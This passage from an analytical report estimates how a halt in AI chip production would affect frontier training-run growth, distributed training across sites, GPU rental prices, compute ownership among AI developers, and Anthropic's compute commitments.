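| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 million (November 2026) | 1.8% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 1.0 million (October 2026) | 1.8% |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 0.82 million (June 2026) | 1.5% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0.74 million (June 2026) | 1.3% |

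The compute at the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Total world compute has grown at the same rate, so the largest site's share has stayed at 2–3%. Few training runs use a whole site, because sites often divide their chips among several jobs and customers.

### How long runs could keep growing

If the stock stopped growing, the time left for runs to grow would be:

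years of headroom = ln(available stock ÷ current run) ÷ ln(yearly growth of runs)

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. A run on 1 million H100e could grow 55-fold before it used every accelerator in the world, which would take 2.5 years at that pace (range 2.2 to 2.9). A run the size of Grok 4's, which would need about 80,000 H100e for three months, would take about four years to reach that limit.

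The world's stock of accelerators normally grows too, so leading companies can keep increasing their share of it for much longer. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would hold all of it after 5.6 years, or after 14 months if the world's total stopped growing.

No company could take every chip, because most of them already serve users, run experiments or do other work such as choosing what people see on social media. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five largest developers together had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the running stock. The largest, OpenAI, had 11% of the stock and divided it about evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in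 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

If those shares still held at the end of 2026, the headroom for a run of 1 million H100e would shrink as follows. The last column gives the year Nesov expects a run of about that size without a shock.

| Chips available for one run | H100e | Headroom | Largest run in three months | Expected without a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every accelerator in the world | 55 million | 30 months | 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations | After 2031 |
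| All chips used by the five largest developers | 21 million | 23 months | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 2030 |
| The half of those used for research | 10.5 million | 18 months | 6.5 × 10²⁸ | Just before 2029 |
| All chips used by the largest developer | 6 million | 13 months | 3.7 × 10²⁸ | Between 2028 and 2029 |
| The half of those used for research | 3 million | 8 months | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| Half of its research chips, with experiments keeping the rest | 1.5 million | 3 months | 9 × 10²⁷ | Between 2027 and 2028 |

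A single developer could therefore train a model of the size expected for 2028 without any new chips, but it would have to stop nearly all its experiments. The 2029 run would need several developers to pool their chips. These figures may be too high, because Nesov puts each leading company's capacity at the end of 2026 at 3–4 gigawatts, which is closer to 3.5 million H100e than 6 million. Using his estimate would subtract about four months from each of the last three rows, leaving zero in the last.

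### Whether longer runs would help

A developer can also train a larger model by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, so the number of chips per run has needed to grow only about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the whole stock would last 38 months instead of 30.

But runs can't lengthen forever. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts a very long run would do better to wait and start a shorter one with better tools. If methods improve by a factor a each year and chips by a factor h, a simple model of this trade-off gives:

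best length in years = 1 ÷ (ln a + ln h)

If methods improve 3x a year and chips improve 1.35x a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the longest training run worth doing lasts 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own estimate. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

A halt in chip production would favor longer training runs, because there would be no better chips to wait for. With h at 1, the best length rises to 10.9 months. The extra time provides 27% more compute, which is less than two months of normal growth. If Nesov is right that current runs last only three months, extending one to 10.9 months would provide 3.6 times the compute, equal to about ten months of growth. But the model would arrive eight months later, which cancels most of the gain.

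### Bringing the chips together

The quickest way to gather chips is to take over someone else's lease, because the servers, network and power supply stay where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That contract gave Anthropic more compute than Nesov thinks was used to train any 2026 model.

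Moving the hardware takes longer. Workers have to disconnect the racks, truck them to another site and test them again, and the chips sit idle in the meantime. The new site also needs enough power and cooling. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, but a shock would leave some half-finished ones without chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest site today. Companies could fill such buildings with older chips from smaller sites.

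A third option is to link neighbouring campuses with optical fibre and train on them as if they were one. In ordinary training, each group of chips works out how the model should change, and all the groups average their results before the next step. Light takes only about half a millisecond to travel 100 km through fibre, so at that range distance is a smaller problem than the amount of data. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Assuming one byte per parameter and 10 seconds per step, the campuses would have to exchange about 8 terabits per second in each direction. Dedicated fibres can carry that, but ordinary internet connections can't.

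### Training across distant sites

Sites that are far apart can exchange data less often. The best-known method, DiLoCo, works in four steps:

1. Each site, called a learner, starts from the same copy of the model.
2. Each learner trains its copy on different data for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each sends the difference between its new copy and the old one to a coordinator, which averages the differences.
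4. The coordinator applies the average to the old model, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result back.

If the learners synchronise every 24 steps, the 10-trillion-parameter example needs about 0.33 terabits per second of bandwidth instead of 8. But in the original version all learners still wait for the slowest one.

Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google (2026) removed most of that waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They split the model into 24 pieces and synchronise one piece at each step while the learners keep training. The coordinator uses updates from whichever learners have reported, waits briefly for others when it has time to spare, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner fails, the others continue, and the failed learner gets a fresh copy of the model when it returns.

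The team then simulated failures at a much larger scale than its real hardware. It assumed that each chip would fail once a year, about ten times the interruption rate per chip in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. With 1.2 million chips, ordinary training that could continue on just its healthy chips spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for decoupled training with eight separate learners. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40% and 80%. Model quality was almost the same, with a 5-billion-parameter model averaging 69.8 on text tests after decoupled training with 1.2 million simulated chips and 69.7 after ordinary training with the same failures.

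Another of the team's experiments resembles what a developer would do in a shortage. Training began with four learners, and up to twelve more joined for part of the run to imitate computers that are free only at certain hours. With all twelve extra learners, decoupled training took 62% of the usual time and ordinary training took 80%. With one to four extra learners, ordinary training was slightly slower than with none, because bringing them in took more time than they saved.

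*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. The training needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, and the model's quality matched that of one trained at a single site.

Nobody has publicly shown that the method works for a frontier model. The team's largest experiment, the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Nesov's estimate for a 2026 model is more than 40,000 times as large. Decoupled training compared better with ordinary training as models grew, which is encouraging, but the team tested this only up to 9 billion parameters.

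Other researchers are working on the remaining delays. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' copies of the model differ slightly instead of averaging them exactly, so most of the exchange happens in the background and the sites wait only for a second, shorter exchange. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) covers sites that train a model and serve users on the same equipment, where synchronising can slow responses to users. Its scheduler checks the measured effect on users before allowing a synchronisation. Both problems would become more common if developers had to train on chips scattered among many sites.

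### Older chips, power and networks

Chips of different generations work badly together when every step has to finish at the same time. If a quarter of the chips run at half speed and all get equal work, the whole group runs at the slow pace and does only 57% of the work it could. Engineers can give slower chips less work, but this becomes harder as the mix grows. Douillard and colleagues tested eight learners on two types of Google TPU. The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and the team then added further variation in speed. When all eight had to wait for each other, they spent 84% of their time on useful work. With the decoupled method they spent 100%, and the models were about as good. The decoupled method includes a brief wait for late learners, and without it the average score on image tests fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

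Memory also limits what existing accelerators can do. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of HBM, while a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has about 20 TB. Older servers can help train a very large model but are poor at running one, and training by trial and error requires running the model many times. Nesov calculates that GB200 and GB300 racks can run models of up to about 20–27 trillion parameters at a reasonable speed, and that Rubin racks could handle about 83 trillion. The model he describes for 2028 has 240 trillion parameters and relies on racks that TSMC's customers have yet to build. If chip supply were cut off at the end of 2026, a developer might have enough chips to train that model but only slow and expensive ways to run it.

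Older chips also need more power for the same work. Nesov estimates that 200,000 H100s draw about 300 megawatts, so a million would need about 1,500 megawatts. New Carlisle, the AI site with the most power today, has about 1,037 megawatts. Training across several sites avoids the need for that much power in one place, which may be its greatest advantage after a shock.

New networking equipment would be scarce too, because network switches contain advanced chips, many of which TSMC makes, and optical links contain chips as well. A developer that takes over a complete site also gets its network, but one that collects racks from many sites may have to build a new one. Training that synchronises infrequently needs fewer long-distance links, and in Google's system the coordinator runs on ordinary processors.

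Even with enough chips and links, the extra compute might produce less progress than before. Nesov assumes that developers have about 200 trillion unique tokens (short pieces of text or other data) to train on. A 2027 model would ideally use 350 trillion and a 2028 model 900 trillion, so developers would have to train on the same data several times. This problem would exist without a shock, and gathering old chips would not solve it.

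### A Taiwan war and AI timelines

Forum writers disagree about how much a war over Taiwan would delay advanced AI. In an older online discussion of TSMC, one commenter wondered whether closing the fabs would matter if enough chips already existed. The commenter doubted that the world's computing power was doubling every 18 months, but the compute in AI chips now doubles about every seven months.

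A simple way to approach the question is to count all the computing that AI chips have ever done. Suppose some future AI system requires X times as much as the total so far. If the stock had been growing by a factor G each year, then:

years on trend = ln X ÷ ln G

years with a fixed stock = (X − 1) ÷ ln G

With 3.3-fold growth and no attrition, the results are:

| Computing needed, compared with the total so far | On trend | With a fixed stock | Delay |
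|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 1.3 years | 3.4 years | 2 years |
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 7.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 100 times | 3.9 years | 83 years | 79 years |

A chip cutoff would therefore delay AI slightly if the necessary computing were nearly done, but would effectively halt it if a hundred times as much were needed. Better algorithms would shorten the delay in either case.

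A scenario posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025 does a similar count for two fictional companies, an American leader and a Chinese rival, from the *AI 2027* forecast. It starts in May 2025 and makes three main assumptions:

- *Growth:* the American company starts with about nine times as much compute as the Chinese one. Its compute grows 3.4-fold a year and its rival's fivefold.
- *War:* an invasion cuts the supply of new compute to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18. The smaller supply then grows as fast as before.
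- *Pooling:* each government gives its leading company the compute of its domestic rivals, which multiplies it by 2.5.

In one version, progress depends directly on accumulated compute. If China invades in November 2026, both companies reach 3 × 10²⁹ operations after 41 months, in October 2028. If the American government does not pool its companies' compute, the Chinese company catches up after 33 months. In the other version, progress depends on the square root of compute, because better algorithms account for about half of progress. The United States then stays ahead unless China steals one of its best models. If China steals a model and also invades in November, the lead shrinks to eight months.

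In a rerun of the first version's equations with different inputs, the American company reaches 3 × 10²⁹ operations after 39 months without a war, 41 months with a war and pooling, and 58 months with a war but no pooling. With pooling, it would have done nearly 90% of those operations by month 41 even if it received no new chips after the invasion. Pooling avoids most of the company's delay by taking compute from other American developers and their users.

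The Chinese company would catch up only if its fivefold growth continued through the war. That rate looks far too fast, since Huawei's output in H100e rose only about 50% between 2025 and 2026 and still depended partly on stockpiled Korean memory. If the Chinese company's compute doubled each year, it would have done about 9% as much computing as the American one by October 2028.

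## The 2026 rise in GPU rental rates as a guide to prices after a shock

After a supply shock, a developer that wanted more accelerators would mostly have to rent them from companies that already owned them. The 2026 GPU rental market is a rough guide to what that would cost. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 per chip per hour. This is only a partial guide because growing demand caused most of that rise, whereas a shock would cut chip production.

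### How far rents rose

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against actual deals. The October and March prices are midpoints of the range that covers the middle half of contracts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists that range as $1.45–1.95 in October and $2.00–2.70 in March. By April it was $2.10–2.70. It had been $2.70–3.40 in the first half of 2023, when the H100 was new, so the 2026 rise reversed only about half of the earlier fall.

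Rents for newer chips rose more. Newmoney's *Τα data centers της Ασίας στρέφονται στην αμερικανική αγορά* gives prices from Liquid Compute, a trading platform that tracks more than 200 providers. An hour on a B300 cost $4.55 in late 2025 and $7.72 in late October 2026.

The steepest increases come from a chart by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on data from the price tracker Ornn. Asianet Newsable reported in October that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, and that even the A100 had become more expensive. These percentages depend heavily on the dates chosen. Ornn's H200 price fell from $7 to about $4 in three weeks in May, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*.

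On Nvidia's November earnings call, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, finance chief Colette Kress said that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) at up to twice the old rate, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch. Only the most expensive renewals reached twice the old rate. In March, SemiAnalysis had seen H100 contracts renewed at the same rate that customers agreed two or three years earlier.

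### Why the indexes disagree

Four measures of the H100's hourly price in 2026 differ by almost half.

| What the figure measures | Date | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, middle of the SemiAnalysis range | April | $2.40 |
| Completed rentals from specialist GPU clouds | 16 October | $2.74 |
| Rates that providers advertise for immediate use, median | 12–18 October | $3.53 |
| "Implied" rental price | 28 November | $2.95 |

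The two October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large customers negotiate in private and usually pay less than the advertised rate. Advertised rates also move late, because a provider typically sets one price for on-demand use (hourly rental with no commitment), leaves it alone for months, and changes it when its machines are nearly full or too empty. SemiAnalysis therefore treats the share of machines in use as a better day-to-day guide than price to demand for on-demand rentals.

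The November figure comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An implied price is usually calculated from other prices instead of observed in a rental, and this one can differ widely from prices reported elsewhere. On 28 November it was $10.85 for the B300, about 50% more than Liquid Compute's $7.19 four days earlier.

SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite index, which blends many kinds of price and gives the most weight to the largest clouds. To keep out errors, the index rejects any provider's price that jumps implausibly far in one step. After a real shock, this filter could also reject genuine increases and keep the index too low while prices were rising fastest. The prices of completed rentals and one-year contracts would probably be the best guide to the market.

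### Unsold servers in November

On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". 李 relays its main findings:

- An executive at a company that runs AI models for others said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks.
- Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year Blackwell leases at up to 20% below October's average.
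- Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.
- At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

The two largest falls come from individual accounts, while the measured fall was less than 10%. SemiAnalysis also saw prices drop and then recover slightly. In the week to 28 November, implied prices rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the B300.

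The state of the rental market was still unclear in early December. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some startups had rented too many servers and were quietly trying to rent out the surplus. TechCrunch, cited by 张, found on 3 December that three index publishers (SemiAnalysis, Ornn and Silicon Data) still reported fairly stable prices. Their data come mostly from specialist GPU clouds and leave out much of the largest providers' business. Rents in early December were therefore probably somewhat below their October peak but well above their level a year earlier.

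### Demand or supply

Prices and quantities rose together in 2026, as happens when demand grows faster than supply. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's stock of accelerators would have grown by about 65% between October and March, yet H100 rents rose by 38%. SemiAnalysis attributes the extra demand mainly to AI agents, image and video generation, and newly funded AI companies. AI developers also kept renewing their old H100 contracts, so those chips never came back on the market.

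Rental rates rose more because new supply was slow to arrive. By March, customers had already booked all the capacity due to start up before August or September. Higher memory prices made servers more expensive, as Liu also reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Higher rents should have encouraged cloud companies to build, but for a time the cost of servers led some to postpone or cancel new clusters.

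November's fall had a supply cause too. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres to get approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*). Data centres in Asia that had served Chinese customers offered their spare capacity to Americans, Newmoney reports, and *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes thousands of B300s going up for sale. Buyers outside China could therefore get more chips, even though no new ones had been made. Ornn's 8.8% fall covers days both before and after the rule took effect, so it does not show how much the rule contributed.

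After a shock to production, supply would respond to higher rents even more slowly than in 2026, when buyers knew that more chips would arrive within months. With Taiwan's plants stopped, higher rents could increase supply only from accelerators that already exist, such as idle ones, those awaiting installation, and old ones that owners would otherwise retire. However, demand might not keep growing as it did in early 2026. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a recession and make it harder for AI companies to raise money, which would hold rents down.

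### What a 20% shortfall would do to prices

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity on offer rises in response. If both stay constant, then:

new price ÷ old price = (1 − shortfall)^(−1 ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply))

The shortfall is the share of compute that buyers would have wanted at the old price but can't get. If chip supply stopped completely, the shortfall would reach 20% after about 30 weeks, according to the earlier estimates.

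No published measurement of the elasticity of demand for rented GPUs seems to exist, so the example assumes three values:

- *0.3* follows SemiAnalysis's judgement that demand is "relatively inelastic (for now)". It argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so users would keep paying. SemiAnalysis also helps to arrange GPU rentals, and its own staff use AI heavily.
- *1.0* comes from spending on AI models. Kress said that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, while TechCrunch reported that overall spending had stalled. If spending was flat, use must have grown about 2.5-fold, which gives an elasticity of 1. Better models also attracted users in those months, so the response to price alone was probably smaller.
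- *0.5* is a value between them.

| Elasticity of demand | Price rise with no extra supply | H100 rent, starting from $2.74 | Price rise if supply elasticity is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110% | $5.76 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 56% | $4.28 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 25% | $3.43 | 22% |

A supply elasticity of 0.1 means a 10% rise in rents increases the supply of compute by about 1%. Even this weak response reduces the price rise by a third when demand is least elastic, but it has little effect when demand is elastic.

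By the same formula, the 38% rise in 2026 is equivalent to a shortfall of 9% at an elasticity of 0.3, 15% at 0.5, or 28% at 1.0, assuming supply did not respond. The shortage in early 2026 was therefore about as severe as the one a complete stop would cause after 25 to 35 weeks.

The formula is less reliable for larger losses. One year after a complete stop, the shortfall would be about 52%, and rents would be 2.1, 4.3 or nearly 12 times their old level. The last figure is hard to believe because, if the price of AI tools rose by the same factor, it would wipe out even the tenfold return that SemiAnalysis claims for them. Many users would stop using the tools well before prices rose that far.

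Long contracts would concentrate the shortage on buyers without them. Suppose that buyers want 100 units of compute, of which 60 are already under contract, and that a shock removes 20. Buyers hoping to rent the other 40 would find only 20, a shortfall of 50%. At an elasticity of 0.5, their rents would quadruple, compared with a 56% rise if all buyers shared the shortage. Contract holders would then have a strong reason to sublet chips they could spare, which would pull the price back down. In March, SemiAnalysis had already heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

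### Rationing without higher prices

Many buyers in early 2026 could not get chips at the going rate, but the hourly H100 price did not reveal the shortage. SemiAnalysis's price table lists short-term H100 capacity as sold out from February, yet its hourly H100 price was $2.80 in March, slightly lower than in October.

When SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s, a small order, half of the providers were sold out. Customers who already had on-demand machines kept them running so as not to lose access. Some large GPU clouds stopped renting out single servers. Providers could also choose their customers, ask for longer commitments and set start dates that suited their own schedules. Buyers of contracts of four years or more agreed to pay over 20% in advance, which had been unusual. These terms favour companies with plenty of cash and predictable needs.

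The largest clouds also ration machines through account quotas. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) describes this from the perspective of scientific users. A customer often has to request a quota, which limits how many machines of one type the account may use, and a person at the cloud company may have to approve it. An approved quota still doesn't guarantee that machines are available. Sochat and Milroy suspect that clouds also favor customers who spend more, though the companies don't publish how they allocate machines.

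Reserving servers in advance is much cheaper. An Amazon server with eight H100s cost $31.46 an hour in a reserved block, compared with $55.04 to $92.46 on demand. Large simulations need all their machines at once. In one test, a cloud supplied only some of the requested servers, and the researchers paid about $4,000 for these while waiting for the rest, which never arrived.

A shock would probably reduce the availability of GPUs before it raised posted prices. Most large contracts fix the rent for years, so many existing customers would pay the same as before while new customers found nothing to rent. Some contracts protect customers less than they seem to. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google let the customers cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period, which protects them if rents fall but doesn't stop SpaceX from asking for more at renewal.

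### China as a market with restricted supply

US export controls bar China from legally buying Nvidia's best chips, so Chinese prices are the closest available example of prices during a shortage. The table shows traders' asking prices for a server with eight B300s. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) collects most of the prices from Reuters, the Financial Times and the South China Morning Post, and IT之家 gives the October price. The last two columns use November's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar and the Financial Times' international price of $600,000.

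| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of the international price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $0.6 million | 1.0 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.7 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | $1.2 million | 2.0 |
| October 2026 | 18.5 million yuan | $2.8 million | 4.6 |
| November 2026 | 22 million yuan | $3.3 million | 5.5 |

The Chinese price is between about 2.7 and 6.6 times the foreign price, depending on which foreign price is used. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts a server at $500,000–600,000 in the United States, while listings cited by the South China Morning Post run from $770,000 to $1.2 million. The Chinese figures are also uncertain, because the New York Post could not verify the offers it found, and people in the trade warned that many sellers were middlemen or scammers.

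GPU rents rose in China as buyers there lost alternatives. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in early November Nvidia told overseas cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under future contracts. The US rule on remote access followed. B300 rents in China then rose nearly 10% within a few weeks, while Liquid Compute's price, which mostly covers providers elsewhere, fell 7% between late October and 24 November.

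In October, the price-reporting firm SMM (2026) found a server with eight H100s, an older chip, on offer in north-west China for 87,000 yuan a month with a one-year minimum. That is about $2.26 per chip per hour, slightly below the $2.40 for one-year contracts in the SemiAnalysis survey. H200s cost about $3.43 an hour on a five-year lease, with two months' deposit and two months' rent in advance. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad then, which probably limited what owners in China could charge.

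Rents can also fall in a restricted market. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* reported in 2024 that the rent for an H100 server in China had fallen from 120,000–180,000 yuan a month to about 75,000, although the United States had already banned sales of the chip to China. Supply was restricted throughout, so the change must have come largely from demand.

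The B300 server price probably overstates how much a worldwide shortage would raise rents. To recover the $3.3 million price of a server in three years, a buyer would need about $15.70 per chip per hour before paying for electricity, roughly twice the rent outside China. Few such servers change hands, and the price reflects the most eager buyers and the smugglers' risk. However, smugglers can get more B300s by paying more because the factories are still running, whereas if production stopped completely, a higher price would only move existing chips between users.

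## Who would hold the compute after a shock

Five American companies would own most of the accelerators left after a supply shock. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate misses some owners, and Epoch AI had not finished its 2026 figures when it published.

These five are hyperscalers, companies that run large data centres and rent part of them to others. The list of companies that build the leading AI models is different, and some of them own almost no chips.

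| Developer | Compute used, end of 2024 | Compute used, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Growth in 2025 | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million H100e | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 4.5-fold | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.8-fold | Google |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 5.7-fold | Cloud companies |
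| Meta's AI lab | – | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | – | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | – | About 0.6 million | – | Mostly its parent |

The figures come from Epoch AI, except SpaceXAI's, which is Epoch AI's total for the five companies minus the figures for the other four. Chinese developers are missing because Epoch AI has so far covered only American ones.

A company can own much more compute than it uses, as Google does. Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had 3.4 million running. Half of its running compute served Google Cloud, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models took about 35% of that half. The other 1.1 million H100e serving Google Cloud went mostly to outside customers, including Anthropic.

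### What a stop does to the shares

A company's share of the world's compute rises when it adds accelerators faster than others do. If new accelerators stopped arriving, each company would keep roughly the share it had when they stopped, and the companies that had planned to grow fastest would fall furthest short of their plans.

Suppose production had stopped at the end of 2025 and each developer had expected to repeat that year's growth. A year later, with 5% attrition and no chips in the pipeline, Anthropic would have had 17% of the compute it had planned, OpenAI 21%, Google DeepMind 25%, and the world as a whole 29%. Few companies could have repeated that growth, but small, fast-growing companies would still have lost the most relative to their plans.

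For the first few months, the owners' share of compute would gradually rise, because they hold most of the chips waiting to be installed. At the end of 2025, Google had about 1.6 million H100e waiting to be installed, more than Anthropic's whole fleet. After those first months, a company could gain compute only by taking over someone else's, through a lease, a purchase, a merger or a government order.

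### Owning and renting in a shortage

In a simple example, two AI companies each use 1 million H100e when production stops. One owns its accelerators. The other rents them at $2.40 an hour, the April price of a one-year contract, and its leases expire evenly over two years. Rents then double and stay at that level, close to the earlier estimate for a year after a complete stop with a demand elasticity of 1. The example leaves out chip failures.

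| | Day of the stop | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's compute | 1 million H100e | 1 million | 1 million |
| Renter's compute, same budget | 1 million | 0.75 million | 0.5 million |
| Renter's compute, if the owners refuse to renew | 1 million | 0.5 million | None |
| Renter's yearly bill to keep everything | $21 billion | $32 billion | $42 billion |

The owner's advantage is partly financial. The owner could now rent out its chips for $42 billion a year, and gives up that income by using them itself. A renter with a more profitable use could in principle outbid the owner, and the shock would then transfer $21 billion a year from renter to owner without changing who uses the chips.

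The danger in the third row is more serious for a renter, because paying more does not help if the cloud company wants the chips for itself. Most large cloud companies also build AI models, so they could use the chips. A long lease protects the renter from both dangers, but only until it ends.

An AI lab inside a larger company also depends on that company for compute. Epoch AI thinks that about half of Meta's running compute went to its AI lab in 2025, and that Meta used much of the rest to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In a shortage, Meta could give the lab more, though this would somewhat hurt its advertising business.

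### Anthropic's description of its own exposure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a registration statement for its share offering on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic's list is weak evidence of how likely each risk is, and the contract terms are more informative.

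The Tribune reports that Anthropic names military conflict, blockade and natural disaster in Taiwan as threats to its chip supply. The company expects that new plants elsewhere may not reduce the risk much "within the foreseeable future". It also says that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, which left Anthropic short of chips.

Anthropic has spent years on software that spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This helps if one designer raises prices or runs short of chips, but it would help much less if Taiwan's plants stopped, because TSMC makes the chips for all four. Forlini also reports a warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

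By the 10 November amendment, Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the year from the end of September (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Much of this money would pay for accelerators that nobody has made yet. The amounts and dates below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last column is a judgement based on the delivery dates.

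| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | What a stop at the end of 2026 would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | The chips already running |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | The chips already running |
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | The part delivered in 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Nearly all of it, if neither side ends the deal |
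| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Whatever started in November and December |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | 2033–2034 | Probably little |
| AMD, and TPUs for 2028–2031 | $145–170 billion | – | Nothing |

Amazon's contract with Anthropic is the closest to ownership. Amazon built its Rainier campus for Anthropic, and the Indiana site alone held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 40% of the compute Anthropic was using. Anthropic must make up the difference if it spends less than a contractual minimum, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. But that minimum doesn't by itself oblige Amazon to supply a particular number of chips.

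The SpaceXAI deal gives Anthropic the weakest protection, because either company can end it with 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. If a shock came at the end of 2026, SpaceXAI could have all its chips back by the end of May. At full delivery the deal costs $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, which is more than a third of what Tom's Hardware expects Anthropic's five largest contracts to cost in an average year.

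SpaceXAI might prefer to use the threat of taking the chips back to raise the rent, because SpaceX would lose a lot of income if it took them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, Amended* that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic.

Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. It told investors that this compute cost much more than its long-term supply. The total bill was 58% of revenue. If short-term rents rose to 2.4 times their third-quarter level, while Anthropic's long-term compute costs, its own prices and its use of compute stayed the same, the bill would equal its entire revenue. The earlier estimates for rents one year after a complete stop were 2.1 to 4.3 times their starting level at the two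 higher elasticities.

Anthropic could pass some of the cost on to customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Their contracts often let them leave with little notice, but their alternatives would be getting more expensive too. Anthropic has been moving such customers to multi-year deals with discounted rates, which would make it harder to raise their prices.

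OpenAI could also move its research compute to serving customers, which would roughly double its service by the earlier estimate. Anthropic would gain more from the same move. At most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, so moving all the rest would more than triple that service.

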